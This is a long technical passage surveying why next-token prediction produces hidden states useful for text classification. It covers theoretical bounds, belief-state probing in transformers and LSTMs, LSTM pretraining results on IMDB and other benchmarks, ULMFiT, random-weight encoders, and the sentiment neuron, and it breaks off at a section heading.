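The probabilities of 30 words do almost as well as a 768-number average over the whole vocabulary, which is good evidence for the completion idea. But the hidden state does better than either, and the theory does not explain why. One possible reason is that differences between log probabilities are linear functions of the hidden state, so a linear classifier on that state can compare two rare words directly, even when common words such as "The" have nearly all the probability.

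Low pretraining loss alone does not guarantee hidden features that work well on a new task. In *Connecting Pre-trained Language Models and Downstream Tasks via Properties of Representations*, Wu, Lee and Ge (2023) find this for models with this kind of output layer. They recover a guarantee by assuming that the representation space contains what they call an anchor vector.

Wei, Xie and Ma (2022), in *Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?*, specify how the text is generated instead of assuming that the task is natural. Their text comes from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token from each one, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The label is the output of a linear classifier applied to the probabilities of the possible first hidden states, given the whole text. Their analysis assumes a pretrained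 model that predicts a masked token perfectly from the text on both sides, so the theorem is not directly about next-step prediction.

Their main condition is that the hidden states' emission probabilities are linearly independent, meaning that no state's list of token probabilities is a weighted combination of the others'. They also require that every hidden state be possible at the start and that the process be able to keep moving among all of them. A linear classifier on the model's predicted probabilities can then reproduce the label exactly. As in the two-source example, the predicted probabilities are a fixed matrix times the probabilities of the hidden states. Because the matrix's columns are linearly independent, the multiplication can be inverted, just as q = (p − 0.2)/0.6 recovers q from the forecast p.

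The condition fails whenever there are more hidden states than tokens. If the first example had a third source that emits a 1 with probability 0.5, a forecast of 0.5 could mean either that the third source is certain or that it is ruled out and the other two are equally likely. Wei and colleagues expect real language to have more hidden states than tokens. They show that prompt tuning, which adds a trained vector at the start of the input, relaxes the condition so that it applies only to a subset of states containing those that matter for the label.

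A recurrent next-step predictor can partly avoid this problem because its state is also used for later forecasts. Suppose the next element is a 1. The forecast then stays at 0.5 if the third source was certain, but rises to 0.68 if the other two were equally likely. An ideal recurrent predictor must therefore represent the two situations differently even while their forecasts are the same, so a probe on its hidden state could distinguish them when a probe on its output could not.

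The most recent of these theorems adds the cost of learning from a limited number of labels. Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, bounds how much more often a linear probe errs than the best possible classifier on the same context. This result is for token classification, such as deciding whether "Jordan" is a place in a sentence, and not for labelling whole sequences. The probe sees only the features of the surrounding context, or of the preceding words if the model predicts the next one. Simplified, the bound is

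$$\text{excess error} \le C\left(\frac{a}{n} + b\,\epsilon + g + c\,\delta\right)^{\frac{\beta+1}{\beta+2}}$$

Here n is the number of labelled examples and ε is the model's error in predicting tokens. The term g is small when tokens that suggest the same class have similar vectors, and δ measures the mismatch between the evidence in the token forecasts and the true class probabilities. The exponent depends on how rarely two classes are almost equally likely, and a, b, c and C are constants.

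Adding labels shrinks only the first of the four terms. The other three remain, and better pretraining cannot remove δ either. If the label were the parity of the coin flips so far, δ would take its largest value, 1. The theorem also makes many other assumptions, including that tokens favouring the same class appear in similar contexts, that the labelled contexts have the same distribution as the pretraining contexts, and that every token is reasonably common. It is mainly useful for showing where errors can come from.

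### Why a good predictor can forget

In the weak-signal example, a network could ignore the label because it hardly affected any step. A label that strongly affects only a few steps can be just as easy to ignore.

Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, prove that if the past holds at most I bits of information about the future, the best predictor that sees only the last ℓ elements has an average loss at most I/ℓ bits per step higher than one that sees the whole past and knows exactly how the process works. For a hidden Markov model with n states, I is at most log n, so the last (log n)/ε elements are enough to bring the average excess loss down to ε, however far apart the related elements are.

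In the proof, when the short-memory predictor does much worse than a forecast from the full history would, the element that arrives carries information about that history. The element is now inside the window, where later forecasts can use it. The history can supply only I bits of information this way, so the short-memory predictor can't keep doing much worse.

One example is a process that repeats a fixed string of n bits forever. The pattern has a very long range, but a predictor that knows the string can usually find its place from a short stretch. With a string of 1,000 bits, I is about 10 bits, so by the theorem a window of 100 elements keeps the average excess loss below 0.1 bits.

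This doesn't hurt a classifier if the recent elements also reveal the label, as they do with the strong sources, but the classifier can fail if the evidence comes early. Suppose a computer log starts with a code for one of two machines, and the code affects only a single bit 10,000 steps later. A predictor that doesn't retain the code incurs 1 extra bit of loss at that point, or 0.0001 bits per step on average. Its last hidden state could be useless for identifying the machine, although a classifier that pools the states of all steps could still find the code near the beginning.

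Sharan and colleagues draw a similar lesson for language. No single short passage contains the main message of a story, so a model can miss it and still have a good average loss. They suggest judging models at selected steps or giving more weight to less common words, though they suspect versions of their theorem would also hold for some of these measures.

The theorem shows that a predictor can forget with little loss of accuracy, but not that a trained network will forget. Learning to predict from a window can be hard, because there are $2^{100}$ possible windows of 100 bits, far too many to learn one by one. For the two-source process, keeping a running count is much simpler, so a network may learn a long memory instead. But the success of de Jong's memoryless network suggests that a network can forecast pen movements fairly well without remembering earlier ones.

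### Reading beliefs from trained networks

The arguments so far are about ideal predictors. To see what trained predictors do, researchers have used processes simple enough that they could calculate the ideal answer at every step, then looked for that answer in the trained network.

The ideal answer is a belief state, the probabilities of the process's hidden states given everything read so far. In the two-source example, these are q and 1 − q. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state more generally, as any summary of the past that predicts the entire future as well as the past itself does. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, point to an older theorem, which implies that to predict the next step as well as possible, a recurrent network must hold in its state all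 the information from the past that helps to predict any part of the future. The three-source example shows why, since a distinction that doesn't affect the forecast for the next step may affect the forecast for later steps.

For a hidden Markov model, the belief state follows a fixed rule. If η is the row of current probabilities and $T^{(x)}$ is the matrix of probabilities for emitting x while moving from each hidden state to each other one, then reading x changes η to

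$$\eta' = \frac{\eta T^{(x)}}{\eta T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

The top line weighs each possibility by how well it explains x, and the bottom line makes the results add up to 1.

Shai and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next token of such processes, calculated the exact belief state for every possible input, and fitted a linear regression from the network's activations to the beliefs. One process was the source described above, which emits two random bits and then their parity. It has 36 distinct belief states, many of which lead to the same next-token forecast. The distances between pairs of beliefs in the network matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95. Distances between the next-token forecasts matched the network's distances much less closely, with an R² of 0.31. The transformer therefore represented histories differently even when they led to the same next-token forecast.

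The regression worked only when it used the activations of all the layers together, and the last layer alone did poorly. A transformer can drop a distinction from its last layer once the next-token prediction no longer depends on it, because later steps can still access it in earlier layers. A probe on the last layer alone could therefore miss information that the transformer has.

*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) repeated the test with LSTMs and other recurrent networks as well as transformers. Its simplest process, Mess3, is like the first example but has three sources and can switch between them. At each step, the hidden state (the current source) stays the same with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits its own letter, a, b or c, with probability 0.85 and each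 of the other letters with probability 0.075.

The order of the letters matters. After a and then b, the probabilities of the three states are about 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. After b and then a, the first two swap, because the more recent letter is better evidence about the current state. A network that only counted letters would give the same answer in both cases. For longer sequences, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle, which makes an accidental match unlikely.

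After ordinary next-token training, a linear map from the LSTM's activations reproduced this pattern. Riechers and colleagues then used the angle between each pair of beliefs in the network to measure their similarity, and compared it with the true similarity. Across Mess3 and two more exotic processes, R² was between 0.99 and 1.00 for both LSTMs and transformers. The same procedure gave poor fits on networks with random weights, so the architecture alone does not explain the result. For one of the exotic processes, the error fell along with the next-token loss, dropping by more than 80% during the first 20 to 40 passes through the training data.

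They also fitted the activations to the beliefs of a simpler model that remembers only the last three tokens. The match was clearly worse, with R² between 0.50 and 0.88 on Mess3. A short memory would have been roughly enough for these networks, but they learned something close to the full belief state.

A plausible explanation for the linear form is that it lets a network produce many different forecasts from its beliefs with very little further computation. The probability of any future sequence is a linear function of the belief state, as *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains, and 0.2 + 0.6q is the simplest case.

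Not every recurrent network can be expected to do this. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) gives evidence that networks with linear state updates have trouble maintaining probabilities over hidden states, because updating those probabilities requires division, which is not linear. A linear network can avoid the division by keeping a count if the source never changes. But a count is not enough when the source can change, because the network must then discount old evidence at a rate that depends on what else it has read. LSTMs have nonlinear updates, so they do not face this restriction.

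These results show that next-step training can produce almost exactly the features that the theory predicts, but the conditions were favourable. The processes were tiny, and in Mess3 the hidden state strongly affects the next letter, as in the example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The experiments provide little evidence about labels as weak as the one with 0.51 and 0.49. Shai and colleagues note that a complete belief state for natural language would have more dimensions than the network has room for, so a language model must compress it. A label that contributes little to prediction would be an obvious thing to discard.

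### Present, readable and used

A network's state can contain a label that is not linearly readable, and even a linearly readable label need not affect the network's forecasts. The experiments on belief states mostly establish linear readability.

Information about the label is present in the state if some decoder, however complicated, could recover the label from it, which is a weak requirement. A network that stored the last 20 coin flips as 20 separate numbers would contain their parity, but no weighted sum of those numbers would give it reliably. A larger decoder could calculate the parity, but the calculation would then happen in the decoder rather than in the network.

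Even perfect prediction does not guarantee that a label is linearly readable. Shai and colleagues describe a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts the two-random-bits-and-parity process perfectly but does not represent its belief states linearly. Networks trained on the same process did represent them linearly, so linear readability depends on which of the possible solutions training finds.

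In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) found related differences between models trained to fill in masked tokens in artificial text. They could calculate the lowest possible loss on this text, and they brought the models very close to it. Some of the models were LSTMs trained on text from a hidden Markov model, with its hidden state as the label. Larger models did better on the labelling tasks than smaller ones with almost the same pretraining loss. In other experiments, with transformers, accuracy kept rising after the pretraining loss had stopped falling. The same pattern appeared with linear probes, so differences in how well the models responded to fine-tuning did not fully explain it. These models filled gaps rather than predicting the next step, but a next-step loss doesn't determine the form of a model's hidden state either.

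A probe can also recover a label that the network doesn't use. For example, a predictor with no memory, whose state records only the current element, forecasts 0.5 or very close to it at every step on the weak sources. But the mean of its states over 10,000 steps gives the proportion of 1s, and a linear probe on that mean identifies the source about 98% of the time. The classifier works well, but the count comes from averaging the states, which a random-weight control would reveal.

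Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, use "readout fallacy" for the related mistake of assuming that a network has computed the right probabilities because a decoder can compute them from the network's activity. They studied networks trained to estimate a hidden quantity, including recurrent networks that tracked a changing quantity through noisy measurements. Earlier work had suggested that such networks represent the correct probabilities. Kalburge and Lengyel also checked whether the raw inputs were still decodable, and concluded that the networks had mostly recoded their inputs instead of reducing them to those probabilities. Their strictest standard is stricter than classification requires, since leftover detail does no harm if a probe can ignore it. But their result is a good reason not to infer how a network works from what a decoder can extract.

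To find out whether a predictor uses the label, researchers have to change its internal state and see how its forecasts change. The sentiment unit discussed later is a well-known candidate for this test. With the two strong sources, the probability of A after 1, 1, 0 is 0.8 and the forecast for a 1 is 0.68. Changing the state so that a probe reads 0.2 for A should lower the forecast to 0.32. This is easy to pass, because the probe and the output layer may read the same numbers. A harder test is to then give the network another 1. If the network uses the altered number as its estimate of the source, its next forecast should be 0.50, instead of the 0.76 expected without the change. Shai and colleagues did not directly test whether their transformers update beliefs in this way, so their results show that the beliefs are linearly readable, but not how the networks compute and use them.

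## Film reviews and LSTM language models

Nobody can calculate what an ideal predictor of film reviews should remember, so the evidence from real text is mostly error rates, which are harder to interpret. In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, Dai and Le (2015) trained an LSTM to predict the next word of film reviews, then retrained it to classify reviews as positive or negative. Its test error was 7.64%, versus 13.50% for an LSTM trained on the labels alone. Later work suggests that much of this gain arose because the baseline was hard to train.

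### Copying a language model into a classifier

The reviews came from the IMDB dataset, which has 25,000 labelled reviews for training, 25,000 for testing and another 50,000 without labels. They average 241 words and the longest has 2,526, so the network has to process many more steps than it does for de Jong's digits.

Dai and Le compared two kinds of pretraining. One produced a language model, a network that predicts the next word. The other produced what they call a sequence autoencoder, which reads a whole document into its hidden state and is trained to reproduce the document from that state. The autoencoder uses the same LSTM weights for reading and writing.

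After about 500,000 training steps, they copied the word vectors and the LSTM's weights into a classifier that used only the last hidden state. They then fine-tuned everything on the labels and stopped when the error on held-out documents began to rise. These are the test errors:

| Data | Labels only | Next-word prediction first | Reconstruction first | Best earlier method they list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
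| IMDB | 13.50% | 7.64% | 7.24% | 7.42% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 18.0% | 15.3% | 15.6% | 17.1% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 20.3% | 21.7% | 20.3% | 18.5% |
| DBpedia | 13.64% | 1.50% | 2.34% | 1.73% |

The 20 Newsgroups dataset contains emails to be sorted by discussion group, and Rotten Tomatoes contains single sentences from film reviews. DBpedia contains short Wikipedia summaries in 14 categories, and the LSTM read these summaries one character at a time.

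The paper gives two different error rates for its best-known result, next-word pretraining on IMDB. Its table reports 7.64%, but the text reports 8.98% and doesn't explain the difference. Both are far below 13.50%. But a simple classifier that uses only single words and word pairs had already reached 8.78%, so next-word pretraining either beat it by more than a percentage point or narrowly lost to it.

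On Rotten Tomatoes, next-word pretraining did worse than no pretraining, but the difference is only about 15 of the roughly 1,066 test sentences and could easily be chance. The safer conclusion is that pretraining on this small collection didn't help. Adding 7.9 million Amazon film reviews to the reconstruction training cut the error to 16.7%, but the paper doesn't report the same experiment for next-word prediction.

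Dai and Le guess that next-word prediction did worse than reconstruction on IMDB because it is "a short-term objective", so the hidden state learns only to predict the next few words. This is plausible in theory, since a good predictor can discard much of the earlier text, but their results give it little support. If 7.64% is the right figure, the gap on IMDB is 100 reviews out of 25,000, and next-word prediction did better than reconstruction on DBpedia and slightly better on 20 Newsgroups. Fine-tuning also changed all the weights, so a network with a short memory after pretraining could have learned a longer one.

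They also tried training on classification and reconstruction at the same time. This gave an error of 14.70% on IMDB, worse than using the labels alone. De Jong found no benefit from joint training on pen strokes either, although the second task there was next-step prediction.

### Better features or easier training

As with de Jong's digits, pretraining may have supplied useful features, such as which words express praise and how "not" changes the meaning of the words after it, or it may only have supplied starting weights that made the classifier easier to train.

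Dai and Le emphasize that pretraining makes LSTMs easier to train. Their LSTM without pretraining reached 13.50% error with 512 units and careful tuning. When they added units or passed the training signal back through more steps, training broke down. Such changes barely affected the pretrained networks. Those in the IMDB table had 1,024 units, so the baseline was apparently half the size of the networks that beat it.

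In "Semi-supervised Sequence Learning", changing the classification loss reduced an LSTM's error on DBpedia about as much as language-model pretraining did. Without pretraining, the LSTM had an error of 13.64% when it was trained to predict the label only at the end of the text. In another run, it was trained to predict the label after every character, with later predictions given more weight, and the error fell to 1.32%. Pretraining achieved 1.50%. However, the same change to the loss raised the error of the LSTM without pretraining on 20 Newsgroups from 18.0% to 71.6%.

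Maini and colleagues measured the training signal that reaches the hidden state at each word of a long IMDB review. Early in training, in a bidirectional LSTM without pooling, the signal shrank to around $10^{-6}$ near the middle of the review. With pooling, it was about the same at every word. With only 1,000 training reviews, the unpooled network fitted nearly all of them from the words near the two ends, before its gates had learned to pass the signal further. It scored 13 to 14 points lower on new reviews than the pooled networks. Dai and Le's LSTM read in one direction and classified from the last state, so it may have relied too much on how each review ended.

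A better baseline removes most of the IMDB gap. In *Revisiting LSTM Networks for Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Mixed Objective Function*, Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov (2019) trained a one-layer LSTM on the labelled reviews alone. It read in both directions and used max pooling and a vocabulary of 80,000 words. The training signal passed through the entire review instead of only the last 400 words. Starting from random word vectors, the network reached 7.64% error, the same as Dai and Le's figure for next-word pretraining. Pretraining might have improved this network too, but 13.50% was far from the best an LSTM could do without a language model.

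There is also some evidence for useful features. When Sachan and colleagues started from word2vec vectors, the error fell further, to 6.43%. Word2vec learns a vector for each word from the words that appear near it, so this gain came from unlabelled text but not from a recurrent network's memory. Word2vec vectors also lowered the error of Dai and Le's weak IMDB baseline from 13.50% to 10.00%, more than half of the language model's improvement.

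Results with Amazon reviews suggest that the recurrent weights can also carry useful features. An LSTM that started from word2vec vectors trained on those reviews had an error of 23.3% on Rotten Tomatoes, compared with 16.7% for one pretrained to reconstruct the same reviews. Rotten Tomatoes sentences average only 22 words, so difficulty training over long sequences can't explain much of the gap. If pretraining only taught the gates to hold information, pretraining on the Rotten Tomatoes sentences alone should have been enough, but it brought no gain. However, this evidence concerns reconstruction, not next-word prediction.

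Dai and Le found one clear advantage for prediction on short sequences, in images rather than text. They fed CIFAR-10 photographs to an LSTM one row of pixels at a time, with 32 rows per image, and pretrained it to predict the next row. With two layers, this reduced the classification error from 26.0% to 18.0%, while pretraining by reconstruction reduced it only to 25.1%. Prediction may have taught the network something about shapes, or it may have made the second layer easier to train. Dai and Le didn't report a probe on the frozen network, which could have helped to decide between these explanations.

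*Supervised and Semi-Supervised Text Categorization using LSTM for Region Embeddings* (2016) combined better training with unlabelled text. Its LSTMs with pooling, trained on labelled text alone, did much better than earlier LSTM classifiers. Adding features from other LSTMs trained on unlabelled text improved the results again.

### How ULMFiT made transfer more reliable

Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, argue that fine-tuning a language model was a good idea, but researchers did not yet know how to do it. They object that Dai and Le's method needed millions of documents from the same domain. That is fair for Rotten Tomatoes, where the best result used the Amazon reviews, but on IMDB its own 75,000 training reviews were enough.

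Their method, ULMFiT, uses a three-layer LSTM and has three stages:

1. Train the LSTM to predict the next word on 28,595 Wikipedia articles, about 103 million words. This has to happen only once, because every later task can start from the same network.
2. Continue next-word training on the texts of the target task, such as film reviews. This needs no labels and adapts the network to the way reviewers write.
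3. Add a small classifier and fine-tune on the labels.

Most of the new techniques are meant to stop the later stages from erasing what the network has already learned. Each layer has its own learning rate, which sets how far its weights move in each update. The rate falls by a factor of 2.6 from one layer to the layer below, because Howard and Ruder expect lower layers to hold more general knowledge of the language, which should need less adjustment. All the rates rise quickly during the first tenth of training and then fall slowly.

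The last stage uses gradual unfreezing. The first pass through the data trains only the top layer, and each later pass adds the next layer down until the whole network is training. Without this, the large errors of an untrained classifier could badly damage the layers beneath it.

The classifier does not rely on the last state alone. It receives

$$h_c = [h_T, \text{maxpool}(H), \text{meanpool}(H)]$$

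where H contains the hidden states of as many words as fit in memory. Adding the pooled states is sensible given what Maini and colleagues found later, but the ablations, which remove or replace one part of the method at a time, do not test the pooling separately.

The next table gives errors on held-out training data for film reviews (IMDB), questions sorted into six types (TREC-6), and news topics (AG News).

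| Version | IMDB | TREC-6 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5.00% | 5.69% | 5.38% |
| No Wikipedia training | 5.63% | 10.67% | 5.52% |
| No next-word training on the target texts | 6.99% | 6.38% | 6.09% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole classifier | 6.87% | 6.86% | 5.81% |
| Only the last layer trained on the labels | 6.49% | 16.09% | 8.38% |
| Classifier trained from scratch | 9.93% | 13.36% | 6.81% |

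On IMDB, a network that learned to predict words only from the target texts got most of the benefit, cutting the error from 9.93% to 5.63%. Pretraining on Wikipedia cut it by another 0.63 points, or about 16 fewer errors on the 2,500 held-out reviews. Wikipedia helped far more on TREC-6, whose roughly 5,500 short questions give a language model very little text to learn from.

Training only the last layer is the closest these experiments come to testing frozen features. On IMDB, this beat training from scratch by more than three points, so the language model probably contained features that made sentiment easier to classify. It had already trained on film reviews, though without their labels. On AG News, the frozen layers did worse than training from scratch, and they seem to have done so on TREC-6 too. Features that help with sentiment are evidently not always good enough for classifying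 news. The experiments had no random-weight control, so part of the IMDB result could come from the architecture.

With ordinary fine-tuning, error on IMDB was lowest after one pass through the training data and then rose. With ULMFiT, it stayed about the same or kept falling. Howard and Ruder take this as a sign that ordinary fine-tuning destroys knowledge from pretraining. If so, that would suggest pretraining had supplied useful features, since there would be little to destroy if it had supplied only a convenient starting point. But smaller and slower updates can also reduce overfitting in a network with no such knowledge, and Howard and Ruder did not apply the same schedule to a network trained from scratch.

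The method helps most when labels are scarce. With 100 labelled reviews and no other review text, ULMFiT matched a network trained from scratch on 1,000 labelled reviews. When it also did next-word training on 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched a network trained from scratch on 10,000 labelled reviews. On AG News, ULMFiT with 100 labels matched training from scratch on 2,000 labelled examples without the extra unlabelled text, and on 5,000 with it. The paper's headline claim of matching training on 100 times more data therefore depends on having a lot of unlabelled text from the task, which is often easy to get for film reviews but may not be for medical notes.

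With all the labels, ULMFiT reached a test error of 4.6% on IMDB, well below Dai and Le's 7.64%. The 4.6% comes from averaging the predictions of two models, one processing the text forwards and the other backwards. A single model had an error of 5.3%. *Low Resource Text Classification with ULMFit and Backtranslation* (2019) reports somewhat worse results from rerunning the published code.

Sachan and colleagues got a similarly low error from unlabelled text without training a language model, though they did start from pretrained word2vec vectors. Their one-layer LSTM reached 4.32% with added losses that favour confident predictions and penalise changes in the answer when the word vectors change slightly. Their unlabelled data included the test reviews without their labels, an advantage that a classifier for new reviews would not have.

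### Encoders with random weights

None of these experiments applied the same classifier to an untrained LSTM. The closest evidence comes from sentence encoders, networks that turn a sentence into one vector. Wieting and Kiela compared two well-known trained encoders with three kinds of random ones, all frozen, on ten tasks, including sentiment, question type and similarity of meaning.

InferSent, one of the two trained encoders, learned from labelled sentence pairs to tell whether one sentence follows from another. SkipThought, the other, learned to predict the words of neighbouring sentences, which took about a month of training. The simplest of the three random encoders multiplied each word vector by a random matrix and pooled the results. The other two were an untrained LSTM that reads in both directions and an echo state network, a recurrent network whose random weights are scaled so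 that the influence of old inputs fades.

On average, the best random encoder for each task scored 1.7 points below InferSent and 0.4 points above SkipThought. SkipThought used older word vectors and might have beaten the random encoders with better ones. On film-review sentences from the Rotten Tomatoes collection, the echo state network reached 78.1% accuracy, against 79.7% for InferSent and 79.4% for SkipThought. Dai and Le's LSTM had reached 78.3% on the same collection after next-word pretraining and full fine-tuning. This comparison is rough because the test splits and word vectors differ, but it gives little support for pretraining on 10,000 sentences.

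Much of the useful information came from the pretrained word vectors that the random encoders kept. When Wieting and Kiela randomized these vectors too, the average score fell by 5.4 points, and accuracy on the film-review sentences fell by 8.6. A classifier can predict sentiment fairly well from which words are present and roughly what they mean.

Training helped more on a test of word order, in which the classifier had to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Pooled random projections scored 49.8%, no better than guessing, because they ignore order. The echo state network scored 62.9% and SkipThought 69.4%. So SkipThought had learned something about sentence structure that hardly helped on the ten main tasks. It might help more on a task that depends on long arguments or heavy irony.

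Evaluation details can affect accuracy as much as training does. InferSent's published accuracy on customer reviews was 86.3%, but a retrained version scored 83.4% after Wieting and Kiela corrected how it pooled over the padding in short sentences. This 2.9-point drop is larger than InferSent's average lead over random encoders.

These results do not establish how well an untrained LSTM would classify IMDB reviews. The texts were single sentences, and neither trained encoder was an ordinary next-word predictor. An untrained network's last state might retain very little of a 241-word review, although pooling states across the review could recover much of the lost information.

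### What has replaced these LSTMs

Transformers have replaced LSTMs in both parts of this work. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) describe how BERT and similar models greatly improved on LSTMs for classification. These models, which are trained to fill gaps in text, remain popular even though most research has moved to text generators. BERT's standard version was downloaded 90 million times in March 2025.

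The alternative is to prompt a large language model for the label, with no training on the task. The model classifies by predicting the next word, as in the emoticon example from Saunshi and colleagues. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compares the two approaches. The table shows some of its results alongside ULMFiT's from 2018.

| Method | IMDB | AG News | DBpedia |
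|---|---|---|---|
| ULMFiT | 95.4% | 95.0% | 99.2% |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 93.4% | 94.4% | 99.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted without examples | 96.5% | 91.4% | 98.8% |

The lower two rows give macro F1, the F1 score averaged over classes, which is almost the same as accuracy here, and their test sets were smaller than ULMFiT's. Allowing for those differences, the old LSTMs look surprisingly good. These benchmarks had little room left for improvement, so a large gain on them was not the reason transformers replaced LSTMs. The language model's lead on IMDB is hard to interpret because the reviews have been public for years and may well be in its training data.

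Cost is a good reason to keep using a small model. Valdes Gonzalez estimates that labelling a million IMDB reviews costs about $33 with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that scored 94.8%, and $1,175 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Prices change and newer language models are available, but a company with a fixed set of labels and millions of texts would still do well to try a small model first.

The best method also depends on the task. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), most prompted language models matched or beat a fine-tuned BERT-like model on sentiment, but fine-tuned models beat most prompted ones on genre and topic. Genre and topic labels follow specific guidelines, which a model can learn more easily from examples than from a short prompt.

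Some researchers still train classifiers on a next-word predictor's hidden states, now using much larger networks. *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with prompting and with fine-tuned BERT-like models. The fine-tuned models performed best on Chinese hate speech, including posts disguised with emoji or similar-sounding words. On detecting false statements, a classifier on a language model's hidden states reached 89.3% accuracy, while the best BERT-like model reached 75.7%. The language model had 8 billion parameters and far more factual knowledge, so its size and training data probably explain much of the difference.

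## One unit that tracks sentiment

Fine-tuning changes a language model's weights, so most of the film-review results above leave it unclear how much the models had learned about sentiment before training on labels. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, froze its weights, and fitted a linear probe to its state. The probe beat the best earlier result on a well-known set of film-review sentences, and on IMDB one of the network's 4,096 units did almost as well as all of them together. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) later found that a probe does about as well without that unit. The two findings are compatible because the network holds information about sentiment in many places.

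### A month of predicting bytes

The network reads text as bytes, which in plain English text are single letters, spaces or punctuation marks. The training data were 82 million product reviews written between 1996 and 2014, about 38 billion bytes. One pass through the data took a month on four graphics processors. The network is a multiplicative LSTM, a variant in which the current input also changes how the old state feeds into the new one. It learned faster than an ordinary LSTM of the same size and ended with a loss of 1.12 bits per byte.

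Earlier frozen encoders had done poorly on sentiment, and Radford and colleagues suspected that the training text was part of the reason, so they chose to train on reviews. SkipThought, for example, was trained on novels, which have little in common with product reviews.

To classify a text, the researchers ran it through the frozen network, took the final cell state, squashed each number into the range from −1 to 1, and fitted a linear probe (logistic regression). The main test was the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a relabelled version of the Rotten Tomatoes sentences. Trained on its 6,920 labelled training sentences, the probe reached 91.8% accuracy. The previous best was 90.2%, from an ensemble of 30 models, some of which could also have used the Treebank's labels for individual phrases. On the finer-grained version of the task, the probe scored 52.9%, just below the record of 53.6%.

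According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the probe needed only 11 labeled sentences to match a convolutional network trained on all 6,920, and 232 to match the 30-model ensemble.

This is much better evidence about next-step features than a fine-tuning result, but Radford and colleagues left out two of the usual comparisons. They did not train the same network on the labels alone or fit a probe to an untrained copy. The network was also trained on far more review text than its competitors. Some of its advantage must come from that text, and another way of learning from the same reviews might have worked too.

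Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Language Modeling*, unintentionally supplied part of the missing evidence. They wanted to train the same network faster, so they tried many batch sizes and learning rates, some of which worked badly. After each run they froze the network and fitted a probe. These are some of the runs, all with 4,096 units and one pass through the reviews:

| Loss in bits per character | Treebank accuracy | IMDB accuracy |
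|---|---|---|
| 1.110 | 89.0% | 92.1% |
| 1.218 | 87.1% | 87.9% |
| 1.280 | 79.4% | 77.6% |
| 1.380 | 75.2% | 74.8% |
| 1.476 | 65.4% | 67.3% |

The architecture and the text are the same in every row, so neither can explain a gap of more than 20 points. Sentiment was easier to read from the states of networks that predicted reviews better. Even the worst network had learned something, so an untrained one would probably score lower. The relationship is looser among well-trained networks. A longer run by Puri and colleagues predicted text better than the original network (1.090 bits against 1.12) but scored lower on the Treebank, at 90.6%. A network with 8,192 units improved on both measures, with 1.038 bits and 93.8%, although a probe on that network also has twice as many features.

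### Why an L1 penalty exposed the unit

With 4,096 features and sometimes only a few dozen labels, a probe can easily overfit. Radford and colleagues therefore added an L1 penalty to its loss:

$$\sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot c_i+b)}\right)+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{4096}|w_j|$$

Here $c_i$ is the final cell state for text i, and $y_i$ is 1 for a positive text and −1 for a negative one. The first sum is the ordinary classification loss. The second is the total size of the weights, and λ sets how much it matters.

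The L1 penalty pushes each weight towards zero with the same force, however small the weight is. A weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it would reduce the classification loss by more than λ per unit of weight. The more common L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights and pushes less as a weight shrinks, so it leaves many weights small but not zero.

For example, suppose one unit has the value 1 after every positive text and −1 after every negative one, while a hundred other units have the values 0.1 and −0.1. The probe has to give positive texts a score of 1. Under L1, the penalty is smallest with a weight of 1 on the strong unit and zero on the others, because the weak units would need a total weight of 10 to produce the same score. Under L2, the penalty is smallest with a weight of 0.5 on the strong unit and 0.05 on each weak one, so the weak units supply half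 of the score.

Much like the L1 case, the real probe used "surprisingly few" of the units, OpenAI reports. Among those that contributed most, the researchers found one that followed sentiment closely. Its final values on IMDB reviews form two separate humps, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this single number classifies 92.30% of the 25,000 test reviews correctly. A probe on all 4,096 units reaches 92.88%, a difference of 145 reviews. Dai and Le's best fine-tuned LSTM was about as accurate as the full probe.

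The small gap does not establish Radford and colleagues' claim that this unit holds almost all the information about sentiment that the network retains. In the example with a hundred weak units, the strong unit alone is as accurate as all 101 together, yet the weak units contain exactly the same information. An L1 penalty selects a compact set of useful features and gives zero weight to those that add too little to the set, even if they would work well by themselves.

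A linear probe would work equally well if sentiment were spread over hundreds of units, so its success doesn't explain why a single unit tracks sentiment. Radford and colleagues offer two tentative reasons. The first is that sentiment probably helps a great deal with predicting a review, because someone who has just called a product useless is unlikely to recommend it in the next sentence. In terms of the two-source example, sentiment is closer to the strong sources than to the weak ones. The second is that an LSTM's gates act on each memory cell separately, so a cell whose gate stays open can keep its value over many characters, whatever the other cells do. This may favour storing a long-lasting property in one cell.

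Other training runs also produced a sentiment unit. The revised version of *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2018) adds a second network, trained with a slightly different parameterisation of the weights. That network's best single unit, chosen on held-out data, scores 92.42% on IMDB. Donnelly and Roegiest also retrained the original network and found a sentiment unit, though in theirs high values meant negative sentiment. All these networks were trained on the same Amazon reviews, so a network trained on novels might have no comparable unit.

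### Changing the unit changes the text

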